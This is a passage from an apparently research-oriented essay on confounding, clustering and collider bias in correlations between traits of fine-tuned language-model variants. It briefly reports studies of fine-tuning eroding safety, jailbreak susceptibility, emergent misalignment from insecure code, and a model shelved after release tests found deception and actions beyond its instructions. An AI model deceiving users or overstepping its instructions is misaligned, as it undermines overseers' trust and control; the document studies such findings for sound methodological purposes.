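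The two recipes taught tool use about equally well, so a developer who tested only that would see little reason to prefer one. But in a collection that included both kinds of run, the scores for following instructions, writing code and avoiding falsehoods would rise and fall together, and the pronoun scores would move the opposite way.

Joshi and colleagues trained one model on chemistry questions, using two training methods and many combinations of settings, and measured nine categories of existing abilities and safety behaviour. The changes in most categories were strongly correlated. The base model and the questions stayed the same, so the correlations must come from differences in the training recipes. This does not rule out causal links between the abilities, since a model that stops following instructions may fail a coding test for that reason. The losses were concentrated in tests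 that require free-form responses. At the highest learning rate, scores on those tests fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. A general loss of the ability to write a valid response could therefore lower many scores at once.

Learning rates affect safety behaviour too. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), a Llama 2 chat model gave highly harmful responses to 0.3% of test prompts before fine-tuning. After one pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, in batches of 128, it did so for 16.1% of prompts with a learning rate of 0.00002 and 34.2% with 0.00005. The higher rate also roughly doubled the percentage at the three smaller batch sizes. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a higher learning rate on Alpaca reduced a model's safety score slightly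 and its helpfulness score greatly. If some teams use high learning rates and others use low ones, safety and helpfulness will correlate across their models, even if neither affects the other.

The evidence on longer training is mixed. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave highly harmful responses to 31.8% of prompts after one pass through Alpaca and 23.0% after five. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that harmfulness stayed level or rose with more passes. Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting begin early in a run, so cutting the run short would not have prevented it.

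The effect of a recipe also depends on the training data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, researchers kept the questions from two public datasets but replaced the original answers with the base model's own. With the same recipe, training on these answers damaged safety much less than training on the original ones. New content therefore appears to cause most of the damage, and the learning rate affects how severe it is. A researcher who recorded only the datasets, or only the settings, would miss part of the common cause.

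### Variants with differently named datasets

Different dataset names and publishers are weak evidence that the variants in a collection have no common source, because datasets can be built from other datasets. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) started from 83 widely used fine-tuning datasets and had language models read their documentation to find out what each was made from, then what those sources were made from, and so on. The search led to 430 datasets with 971 links between them. One collection of maths problems was a direct source for 19 other datasets.

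Even the people who assemble datasets can miss the overlap. In open-instruct-v1, 46% of the entries were redundant because the same source had been added by more than one route. Caco-1.3M contained about 38% of a maths benchmark that its makers had never added directly. Redundancy as high as open-instruct-v1's is unusual, and only 17 of the 83 datasets Li and colleagues examined had a rate above 1%. But they counted only exact matches, which miss rewritten text. Two datasets can also share an ancestor without either containing duplicates.

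The objection is stronger for general-purpose data than for maths. Li and colleagues found no earlier source for 68% of the general-purpose datasets, compared with 38% of the maths ones, and general-purpose chat data probably influences traits like flattery more than maths data does. However, their method relies on documentation, so it cannot detect sources that developers did not disclose.

For each link, Li and colleagues recorded the source, how the new dataset used it, how confident they were, and the supporting evidence. To settle the objection for a collection of variants, a researcher would also need to know, for each variant:

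- the exact version of every dataset and its share of the training mix
- which model wrote or rewrote the responses, and with what instructions
- which filters the developer applied
- the base model and the full training recipe

Identifying the teacher is especially important because two datasets can have the same teacher without sharing any sentences. If complete records showed no shared data, teacher or settings, the objection would succeed, although a shared base model could still explain the correlation. If the records showed a shared source, it might be a common cause, but it might also have had no effect on one of the traits. To find out, someone would have to retrain models without that source, as Murray and colleagues did with coconot.

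### When a common cause hides or reverses an effect

A common cause can also make a real effect look smaller than it is, or look like its opposite. Suppose that flattery does increase overclaiming, with a coefficient of 0.5. Let U now be the amount of customer-service chat in a variant's training data. In these chats, the assistant flatters customers, but lawyers have deleted every exaggerated claim. The chats therefore raise flattery and directly reduce overclaiming:

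A = 0.8U + 0.6e

B = 0.5A − U + 0.6e′

The covariance of A and B is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the standard deviation of B is 0.9, so the correlation is −0.33. The more flattering variants therefore overclaim less on average. But if a developer raised a variant's flattery by 1 without changing its share of these chats, its overclaiming would rise by 0.5. Among variants with the same U, the correlation is positive, at 0.45.

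If the direct effect of the chats on overclaiming were −0.625 instead of −1, it would exactly cancel the effect of flattery, and the correlation would be zero. An exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but in a sample of a few dozen variants, a partial cancellation can also leave a correlation too small to distinguish from zero. A developer who finds no correlation between flattery and overclaiming therefore cannot assume that training a model to flatter will leave its overclaiming unchanged.

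## Shared base models and the limits of statistical adjustment

Variants that share no fine-tuning data, teacher or settings may still share a base model. If one base model tends to flatter and overclaim and another does neither, the two traits will correlate across a collection of variants from both models, even if fine-tuning changed neither trait. Researchers can correct for this more easily than for a hidden dataset, because they can often find out each variant's base model.

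### What variants inherit

Most of a model's training happens in pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict large amounts of general text. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* compared the cognitive biases of fine-tuned models, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instruction data. When a clustering algorithm grouped the models by their biases alone, the groups matched the pretrained bases with two exceptions.

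*The One-Word Census* (2026) found a weaker resemblance in a wider set of models. It compared 105 models by the unusual one-word answers they shared. Of the 93 models with a relative in the study, 56 had a relative as their closest match, while about 43 would be expected if family made no difference. Relatives included successive generations, such as Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, so some of the resemblance may come from a developer's data and methods.

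Variants don't inherit every trait from the base model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied seven biases in which a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, sways the model's response. Pretrained models almost never followed the cues, but the tuned versions did. For traits like these, the base model's score is a poor guide to what its variants have in common.

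### A twin study of jailbreaks

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the design of human twin studies to separate the influence of a pretraining run from that of its data. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The study used 25 pretraining datasets, with three small models trained on each from different random seeds. Two copies of each model then went through the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models.

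Every model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and its score on a prompt was the share of coherent responses in which it did not refuse. Chang and colleagues then correlated the scores of each pair of models across the prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses.

| What the two models share | Average correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
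| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.173, compared with 0.032 for sharing only the data. The order was the same for all 25 datasets. Even models from repeated pretraining runs with the same data and seed correlated with the originals and with each other at only 0.844 on average.

These correlations concern which prompts succeed against a model. The overall success rate is closer to a trait score, and the pretraining data mattered much more for that. Differences in data accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall rate, differences between runs on the same data for 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples for 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data.

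A base model depends on both its pretraining data and its particular training run, which together accounted for about 81% of the variance in the overall rate. The share would be lower in an ordinary collection, where fine-tuning data also differ. The models also had only a billion parameters and came from a single family. Still, the results suggest that researchers who want to hold the base model constant should match models on the exact checkpoint, because two models pretrained on the same data are different base models. When Chang and colleagues ranked two datasets by testing one model from each, they got the order wrong in 23.4% of comparisons.

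Base models can make two traits correlate if those that score high on one trait also tend to score high on the other. The study measured only one trait, so it does not show that this happens.

### Correlations within and between base models

When they do, the correlation across a whole collection can differ from the correlation among variants of any one base model, and even have the opposite sign. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The table gives invented scores for nine variants, three from each of three base models.

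| Base model | Flattery scores | Overclaiming scores, in the same order | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 20, 30, 40 | 30, 20, 25 | −0.50 |
| G | 40, 50, 60 | 40, 30, 35 | −0.50 |
| H | 60, 70, 80 | 50, 40, 45 | −0.50 |
| All nine variants | | | +0.70 |

The positive correlation comes entirely from differences between base models. H's variants have the highest averages on both traits, and F's have the lowest. Among G's variants, the more flattering ones tend to overclaim less, but a developer who starts from G and knows only the overall correlation would expect the opposite.

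*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) compared a measure of how similarly a language model represents two languages with how well the model's skill at picking out names transferred from one language to the other. The correlation was positive within each of three models (+0.37, +0.51 and +0.60) but negative (−0.18) when all 396 results were pooled. The model with the highest average similarity had the lowest average performance, which pulled the pooled correlation below zero.

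A correlation between groups often disappears within them. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) examined how a model's confidence relates to how much its answer depends on its written reasoning. The averages of these two measures had a correlation of −0.97 across languages, but among test items within a language the correlation was −0.01. According to the paper, a cause that acts on a whole language would produce this pattern. Similarly, if a base model raises both traits in all its variants, the traits would be correlated across base models but not among variants of the same one.

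### How much information related variants carry

Shared base models also make correlations less certain than they would be with the same number of independent variants. This problem is separate from confounding and arises even if a base model's flattery is unrelated to its overclaiming. With only ten base models, a few may happen to be high on both traits. If each has 20 variants, each coincidence is counted 20 times and can look like strong evidence.

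The size of the problem depends on the intraclass correlation of each trait, the share of its variance that lies between base models and not among variants of the same one. If the two traits are unrelated and each base model has m variants, the sampling variance of their correlation is larger than it would be for independent variants by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρAρB

where ρA and ρB are the intraclass correlations of the two traits. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the corresponding formula for regression. If either trait varies only among variants of the same base model, its intraclass correlation is zero and there is no inflation.

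Suppose that 200 variants come from 10 base models, 20 from each, and that both intraclass correlations are 0.5. The factor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5.75, so the 200 variants provide about as much information about the correlation as 35 independent ones. A correlation of 0.14 would be statistically significant at the 5% level with 200 independent variants, but it would have to reach about 0.33 with 35.

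More variants of the same ten base models add little information. Two thousand of them would count as about 39 independent variants, and no number would count as more than 40, whereas 200 variants from 100 base models would count as 160. Uneven groups lower the count further. If 200 variants came from ten base models, with one supplying 110 and the other nine supplying 10 each, they would count as only about 12.

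These figures are rough, partly because ten base models are too few groups to estimate the intraclass correlations well. The usual corrections for clustered data are also unreliable when there are few groups. Cameron and Miller note that "few" can mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50, depending on the situation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, warns that in panels of 11 to 20 models, tests designed to give 5% false positives actually give 8% to 12%.

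Early research on correlated abilities had few models to work with. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found an average correlation of 0.56 among 27 tasks and summarised the pattern with three broad abilities. They analysed 29 models as separate cases and urged caution because the sample was small. The effective sample was probably even smaller, because 17 of the models came from two developers, OpenAI and Cohere.

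Repeated test prompts cause a similar problem. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, analysed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Because responses to the same prompt resembled one another, the data held only about as much information as 1,716 independent responses, and the published confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide. The main differences between model generations still held in a test that accounted for this.

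### Adjusting for the base model

The simplest adjustment is to subtract the base model's score from each variant's score. This works if the base model's score carries over to the variant in full, but it overcorrects if fine-tuning preserves only part of it. Suppose one base model scores 20 on both traits, another scores 60 on both, and fine-tuning halves every score. The first model's variants change by −10 on both traits and the second's by −30. These changes are perfectly correlated, although neither trait affected the other. Any error in the base model's score also shifts the measured changes for all its variants.

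Base-model fixed effects avoid both problems. The researcher fits the equation

Bᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βAᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where i is the variant, j is its base model, and αⱼ is a separate level of trait B for each base model. This gives the same β as subtracting from each score the average for all variants of the same base model. In the table above, each base model's flattery scores become −10, 0 and 10, its overclaiming scores become 5, −5 and 0, and β is −0.25. The method needs at least two variants of each base model but does not require a score for the base model itself.

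Another option is stratification, or analysing the variants of each base model separately. It can reveal that two traits are related among the variants of one base model but not another, a difference that a single β would average out. But it needs many variants of each base model to give precise results.

Recent evaluations often use a related method, random effects, which treats the levels of different model families as draws from a bell curve. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) includes such a term to avoid treating checkpoints from the same family as independent observations. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) also lets the effect of model size differ between families, and warns that leaving these terms out would make its confidence intervals too narrow. Random effects are less suited to removing confounding, because if the more flattering families also overclaim more, a random effect may remove only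 part of that difference between families.

None of these methods guarantees that the remaining variation is independent. Cameron and Miller note that clustering can persist after a researcher adds fixed effects. For example, one team might make several variants of a base model from the same dataset.

The base model may also influence how fine-tuning changes a trait. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, and scored the alignment of their responses to hundreds of unrelated questions. They also recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it processed each question before fine-tuning. These activations predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in the alignment scores on questions not used to fit the prediction. Activations from the earlier, pretrained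 model also predicted the scores.

This variation is between questions put to the same model, so the study does not show how well activations would predict which of several models becomes most misaligned. Some questions may also provoke worse responses from any model. Zhang and colleagues point out that the training data also mattered, since otherwise the same model would have got nearly identical scores after training on different datasets. Still, if a base model affects both a variant's starting score and its response to training, subtracting the base score will not remove all of the base model's influence.

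### Inferring causal order from a leaderboard

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to draw causal conclusions from existing model variants. They studied abilities, but the same reasoning could apply to traits like flattery. They used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that listed 4,576 models with scores on six benchmarks. The leaderboard's base-model column often named a model that was itself fine-tuned, so they used names, architectures and sizes to trace 3,360 models to their original base.

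Three statistical dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation in the scores, but the dimensions differed between base models. Jin and colleagues concluded that a causal analysis has to control for the base model. They analysed the variants of each base model separately and looked for a causal structure that fitted several base models at once. This required strong assumptions:

- Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of three hidden abilities, with the same weights for every base model.
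- The abilities affect one another in a fixed order that is the same for every base model, although the strengths of the effects can differ.
- Each ability also varies for reasons of its own, which are nearly independent of the reasons for the others and do not follow a bell curve.

For each base model, they first used independent component analysis, a method that splits correlated scores into independent sources. The split would be ambiguous if the sources followed bell curves. They then tried every way of matching the sources across base models, and kept the match that came closest to fitting a single causal order. The best fit was for variants of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B:

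**general reasoning → instruction-following → advanced maths**

There is also a direct arrow from general reasoning to maths. The labels are interpretations of the hidden abilities. The second ability, for instance, combines IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, with the maths benchmark.

The third assumption largely rules out the possibility that a common cause explains the correlation among variants of the same base model. If a popular dataset contained both formatting exercises and maths problems, training on it would raise both scores, and the method could wrongly count this as an effect of instruction-following on maths. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that the method assumes a causal link between every pair of abilities, even though two of them might be correlated without one.

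The results also depend on which base models they included. When they added two more, the first ability became a trade-off between general reasoning and specialised skills, but the arrow from instruction-following to maths remained. In a separate analysis of maths exams, the method put college maths before elementary and high-school maths, an order they called counterintuitive.

To test the graph's arrow from instruction-following to maths, they fine-tuned base models on the IFEval prompts, using responses written by GPT-4. They compared the results with the average scores of instruction-tuned models on the leaderboard, excluding those specialised in maths. One of the base models they tested, Gemma-2-9B, was not among the four used to build the graph. Each cell gives the instruction-following score followed by the maths score.

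| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After targeted training | Released instruct models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.12, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.05 | 0.53, 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33, 0.23 | 0.50, 0.28 | 0.61, 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.36, 0.29 | 0.55, 0.32 | 0.82, 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.16, 0.13 | 0.63, 0.12 | 0.57, 0.17 |

Jin and colleagues take both comparisons as support for the claim that instruction-following affects maths performance. They suggest that maths questions require a model to interpret instructions precisely and format its answer correctly. The larger gains in the Qwen models also match their graphs, in which this effect is stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

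The targeted training gives much weaker support than the released models do for the claim that better instruction-following improves maths. In Qwen2.5-14B, the maths score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in the released models but only to 0.32 after the targeted training. Instruction-following also rose less in the targeted training, by 0.19 compared with 0.46. But if maths improved in proportion to instruction-following, the targeted result would predict a maths gain of about 0.07 in the released models, and the actual gain was 0.26. The rest probably came from other parts of their training, unless later improvements in instruction-following help maths far more than early ones.

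The difference in instruction-following cannot explain the gap for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The targeted training brought Llama nearly to the level of its released models and took Gemma above the level of its own, yet neither improved at maths. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the gains were roughly in proportion, which fits Jin and colleagues' reading.

The study trained the models on the test's own prompts, so they may have learned to handle those prompts without becoming much better at following instructions in general. In that case, even a true causal link might produce no gain in maths. The study also did not train the same base models on neutral data, so the small Qwen gains could come from fine-tuning in general. A causal link therefore remains plausible for Qwen and doubtful for Llama.

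### Causes that adjustment leaves in place

Adjusting for the base model removes only the differences between base models. In the earlier example, flattery and overclaiming correlated at 0.59 only because of the chat transcripts. Suppose the variants also come from different base models, whose differences double the variance of each trait but are unrelated across the two traits. If half of each base model's variants trained on the transcripts, the correlation across the collection falls to about 0.29. Fixed effects for the base model remove the unrelated variation and raise the correlation back to 0.59. A researcher might take the stronger correlation as evidence of trait spillover, but it still comes only from the transcripts.

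Comparing only variants with the same base model and the same exposure to the transcripts would remove the correlation, but developers often do not publish their training data. Training settings cause the same difficulty. Adjusting for the base model and the data would not have removed the correlated changes in Joshi and colleagues' chemistry experiments.

Even complete records may not be enough for statistical adjustment. If 200 variants cover every combination of ten base models, five datasets and four learning rates once, no two variants match on all three. The researcher can still fit a regression, but only by assuming, for example, that a dataset has the same effect on every base model. The flattering reviews that added 5 points to base model P and nothing to Q would violate that assumption.

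Jin and colleagues also warn that their estimates of the average effect of fine-tuning are causal only if different base models receive similar kinds of training. They consider this assumption hard to justify in practice. It would fail, for example, if people who wanted a good maths model chose Qwen more often. Adjustment also cannot recover the scores of variants that a selection filter kept off the leaderboard.

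## Selection filters and collider bias

A collection of variants contains only those that someone trained, kept, published and scored. If two traits both affect which variants get into the collection, this selection can create a correlation between them without changing any variant's behaviour, whereas a shared dataset or base model creates one by changing the traits themselves.

### From hospital patients to model variants

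In the diagram A → S ← B, the collider S indicates whether a variant enters the analysis. Studying only the included variants holds S fixed, and the resulting distortion is called collider bias.

The idea goes back to Berkson's *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). One of Berkson's examples, retold by the Catalog of Bias, was the use of hospital patients to study whether gallbladder disease might cause diabetes. Either disease can put a person in hospital. A patient without diabetes must be there for some other reason, and that reason may be gallbladder disease. The two diseases can therefore be related among patients even if they are unrelated in the general population.

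In the earlier website example, suppose that flattery and overclaiming are independent yes/no traits, that each occurs in half of 400 variants, and that the site lists every variant with at least one of the two traits.

| | Overclaims | Does not overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters | 100 | 100 |
| Does not flatter | 100 | 100 (not listed) |

Half of the listed variants that flatter also overclaim, compared with all of the listed variants that don't flatter. The correlation between flattery and overclaiming is −0.5 among the 300 listed variants but zero among all 400.

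The same thing happens with continuous scores. Let A and B be independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

T = (A + B)/√2 and D = (A − B)/√2

T and D are also independent with variance 1. Rewriting A and B in terms of T and D gives their correlation:

r = (var T − var D) / (var T + var D)

Among all variants, the sum A + B and the difference A − B have equal variances, so the correlation r between A and B is zero. Keeping only the variants with A + B > 0 removes the lower half of the sum's bell curve. This reduces the sum's variance to 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363, of its original value and leaves the difference's variance unchanged. The correlation becomes (0.363 − 1)/(0.363 + 1), or about −0.47. Keeping only the variants with A − B > 0 reduces the difference's variance instead, and the correlation becomes about +0.47.

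The second rule resembles a developer's decision to release a model when its usefulness (A) outweighs its harm (B). A harmful model is then released only if it is very useful, so the two traits are correlated among released models. Someone who studied only those models might conclude that usefulness causes harm, even though the two traits were unrelated across all the models the developer trained.

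Filtering for both traits, or against both, lowers the correlation between them, while filtering for one and against the other raises it. Suppose a company keeps the chat variants that users rate highest, and users enjoy flattery but dislike exaggerated claims. A variant that overclaims then has to flatter users a lot to be kept, so the two traits will be positively correlated among the variants that remain.

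### Selection that creates no correlation

Some filters depend on both traits and still leave them uncorrelated. This happens when the traits are independent to begin with and the probability of keeping a variant is one function of A multiplied by another function of B:

P(S = 1 | A, B) = f(A) × g(B)

Among the remaining variants, the probability of a pair of scores is then also the product of one factor that depends on A and another that depends on B, so the traits are still independent. A developer who sets separate limits, requiring usefulness above 0 and harm below 0, keeps a quarter of the variants and creates no correlation. The earlier rule created a correlation of 0.47 because it let usefulness make up for harm.

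Separate routes into a sample affect correlations differently from separate limits on each trait. Suppose a website lists 10% of all variants at random, flattery gives a variant another, independent 20% chance of being listed, and overclaiming does the same. The site then lists 10% of variants with neither trait, 28% of those with one and about 42% of those with both. The traits would stay uncorrelated on the site only if it listed 78% of variants with both. Because it lists fewer, those variants are underrepresented and the traits correlate there at −0.13. Hospital admissions can produce a similar bias, which *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* traces to how the hospitalisation rates for different conditions combine.

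Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, extended this reasoning to traits that may already be related. They modelled the probability of selection as

log P(S = 1 | A, B) = δ₀ + δ₁A + δ₂B + δ₃AB

The last term, the interaction, measures how far the selection probability departs from a product of separate effects of A and B. If B depends on A with slope β, and the remaining variation in B is normally distributed with variance σ², then the slope among the selected cases is β + δ₃σ². If δ₃ is zero, selection does not distort the slope, even when both traits strongly affect selection.

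This formula does not cover a hard cut-off on B, because the log of the selection probability then jumps instead of changing linearly. Separate cut-offs on two traits can therefore weaken the correlation between them. If two normally distributed traits correlate at 0.5 among all variants, and a developer keeps only variants below average on both, the correlation among the variants it keeps is 0.27.

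### Adjusting for a collider

Conditioning on a variable means holding it fixed or comparing only cases with the same value of it. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that researchers can introduce bias, such as a false correlation, by conditioning on a collider or by failing to condition on a confounder (a common cause).

Suppose a researcher has the scores of every model, released and unreleased, from the example in which usefulness had to outweigh harm. Across all the models, the correlation between usefulness and harm is zero, which is correct. As a precaution, the researcher then controls for release status. The regression now compares released models only with one another and unreleased models only with one another. The correlation within each group is 0.47, and in the regression each extra point of usefulness goes with 0.47 extra points of harm.

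Controlling for something that depends on the collider also causes bias, as Gkatzionis and colleagues explain. Download counts, for example, depend on release because people can only download released models. A researcher who adjusts for everything on record about a variant may therefore remove the influence of its base model and introduce collider bias in the same regression. To tell a confounder from a collider, the researcher has to know whether the variable came before the traits or after them. Developers choose the base model before fine-tuning, so the variant's traits cannot have influenced that choice, but the variant's release, ranking and popularity all come later.

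### Release tests

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal safety tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was also meant to be considerably better than its predecessor at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

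A study of released models will therefore be missing one that was probably high on both usefulness and deception. Leaving out such a model tends to weaken a positive correlation between the two, whereas the rule in the example created one by allowing more harm from more useful models. One decision is not enough to tell whether OpenAI follows such a rule, because a fixed limit on deception would also have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and a fixed limit would create no correlation between independent traits.

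Release tests can also change the correlation between two failings. If a developer releases a model only if its combined score for deception and exceeding instructions is low, a released model that does badly on one must do well on the other, which lowers the correlation among released models. Petrova and Burden found mostly positive correlations among the behaviours of 24 released models, so this kind of filter is unlikely to explain their result. It may even have made the correlations weaker than they would have been among all the models the developers trained.

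In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use. A comparison of all the models in use within such a company would therefore include only models that had passed a filter.

### Leaderboards

Developers often test several variants privately and submit only one to a public ranking. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite an earlier finding that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a head-to-head contest platform before releasing the best one.

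Suppose that many teams each train 27 variants, that traits A and B are independent, and that each team submits the variant with the highest A + B. Across the submitted variants, the correlation between A and B would be about −0.6. This holds if variants from the same team differ as much as variants from different teams. If half of the variance in each trait lies between teams, the correlation is only −0.23, because each team has less variety to choose from.

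Yang and Chen studied how hidden selection also exaggerates a model's lead over its rivals. The similarity of the variants matters here too. Depending on how similar they are, 27 variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders don't know how many hidden variants there are or how similar they are, so Yang and Chen calculate how much hidden selection a claimed lead could withstand. In one of their illustrations, a lead remains statistically significant with up to 17 hidden variants, provided that the scores of every pair correlate at 0.56 or more.

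Hidden selection mattered for few of the 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, because 391 of the leads were too small to be statistically significant even if nobody had hidden any variants.

A ranking also selects for luck, because the model that comes first has usually been lucky on the particular test questions, so its score overstates its ability. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this overstatement for the top position on 14 benchmarks at between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. Their estimate was 0.9 points for SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task software engineering test. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated overstatement.

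Luck can distort trait correlations in the same way. If a researcher picks the variants with the highest combined score for flattery and overclaiming, then correlates those same scores, the scoring errors contribute to the negative correlation. Xu and colleagues checked their own correction by ranking the models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. A trait researcher could similarly choose variants using half of the test prompts and compute the correlation on the other half. This removes the bias from scoring errors, but not the bias from selecting on the traits themselves.

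### Unpublished runs and missing scores

Researchers who look for surprising side effects of fine-tuning have a reason to publish the runs in which they find one. Suppose a team has the same 400 variants with independent yes/no traits, but discards the 100 that flatter without overclaiming because "nothing happened" in those runs. All the remaining variants that flatter also overclaim, while only half of those that don't flatter do, so the correlation between the two traits is +0.5. To a reader who finds these variants online, that would look like good evidence of trait spillover.

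Leaving out null results also exaggerates the average effect of a dataset. Suppose that many teams each compare one treated run with one control run, that the dataset has no effect, and that noise gives the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If teams publish whenever the treated run scores higher, the published differences average 3.4 points. If they publish only increases of more than 1.96 standard deviations, they publish one comparison in 40, and the published differences average about 10 points.

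Researchers also exclude runs for good reasons, such as a crash or training that failed to produce the intended trait, and Hunter and colleagues excluded some of theirs. Excluding runs does no harm if the reason is unrelated to trait B, but it is risky if a problem such as unstable training both leads to exclusion and changes B.

Another filter operates when some variants lack a score. *Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models* (Delord, 2026) describes a formula for the risk of kidney failure that requires a blood measure of kidney function and a urine test. In Britain, fewer than a quarter of patients with moderate to severe kidney disease had the urine test within a year. Doctors order the urine test when the blood measure declines or when a patient seems at risk for other reasons, such as diabetes. Having a urine result is therefore a collider,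 and analyzing only patients with both results can distort the observed relationships between the risk factors and kidney failure.

A safety team might run an expensive test for overclaiming only on variants that flatter a great deal or have attracted complaints. The variants with scores for both flattery and overclaiming would then be unrepresentative of the full set. If the team chose variants for the test at random instead, the missing scores would not bias the correlation between the two traits.

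### Discarding incoherent responses

Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model produce garbled text, and researchers usually discard these responses before they compute a trait score. This is sensible, because garbled text can't be meaningfully scored for traits like flattery or modesty. But the rule for discarding responses can depend on the training they want to study.

Cundy (2025) ran into this problem while studying emergent misalignment for the research organisation FAR.AI, in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* The experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many. Cundy suspected that a model with few trainable weights cannot learn insecure coding as a separate skill, and instead becomes more like a malicious character who would write such code. If so,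 misalignment should peak at an intermediate rank, because a very low rank would allow little learning of any kind and a very high one would let the model learn the skill without becoming more like the character.

Cundy fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds for each. A judge scored the responses to unrelated questions, and a response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. As predicted, the average rate of misalignment rose until a rank of around 50 and then fell.

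The coherence rule makes the fall hard to interpret. Models that had learned the coding task better, which tended to have higher ranks, more often answered ordinary questions with code snippets, and the judge generally gave these low marks for coherence. A malicious answer written as code might therefore not count as misaligned. Cundy calls this a confounding factor that is hard to remove.

As an invented example, suppose that two models both give malicious answers 2.5% of the time, but 10% of the first model's responses and 40% of the second's are code, which the coherence rule always rejects. If malicious answers are as likely as any others to be code, the measured rates are 2.25% and 1.5% of all responses, so the second model appears a third less misaligned. Dividing by the share of responses that are coherent corrects this and gives 2.5% for both. But if 80% of the second model's malicious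 answers are code, only 0.5% of its responses are both malicious and coherent, and the same division gives 0.8%, about a third of the true rate. Coherence is then a collider, because both a response's malice and the model's training affect whether the response passes.

The evidence for the peak has other weaknesses. Only around 2% of responses were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions. Above rank 192, Cundy also compressed the model's weights to fit them into memory, so the high-rank models differed in more than rank. Statistically significant misalignment remained at high ranks, which would not happen if a shortage of trainable weights were the only cause. The hypothesis may still be right, but a filter that removes more responses at high ranks would also contribute to a fall.

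The analysis contains a second, more ordinary filter. Cundy also tried a dataset called "evil numbers", found no emergent misalignment, and reported the remaining results only for insecure code. That is reasonable in a study of how rank affects misalignment, and Cundy mentions the omission. But anyone using the published results to judge how often narrow training has broad effects would also need to count the evil-numbers runs.

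### How large the bias can be

Many researchers would expect selection bias to be small in practice, and some evidence supports this. Gkatzionis and colleagues used a British study of about 15,000 pregnancies and the resulting children. A child's sex is settled by chance at conception, so it should have almost no relationship to traits of the mother such as her education. By the time the children were 20, only 22.0% of the males and 35.9% of the females were still taking part. All six maternal traits they examined predicted participation, but only two, education and smoking, showed clear signs of a distorted relationship with the child's sex. For education, the estimated interaction (0.133) nearly matched the observed bias (0.134), as the theory predicts.

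Heavy selection on both variables can therefore cause little bias if the probability of selection is roughly the product of a separate factor for each variable. Gkatzionis and colleagues also found in simulations that the bias grows as the interaction gets stronger and the share of selected cases gets smaller.

When a developer keeps the variants with the highest A − B, the formula for r gives the size of the bias. The table shows the resulting correlation between two independent traits. In the last column, other factors, such as cost, account for half of the variation in the score used for selection.

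| Share of variants kept | Decision depends only on A and B | Decision depends half on other things |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
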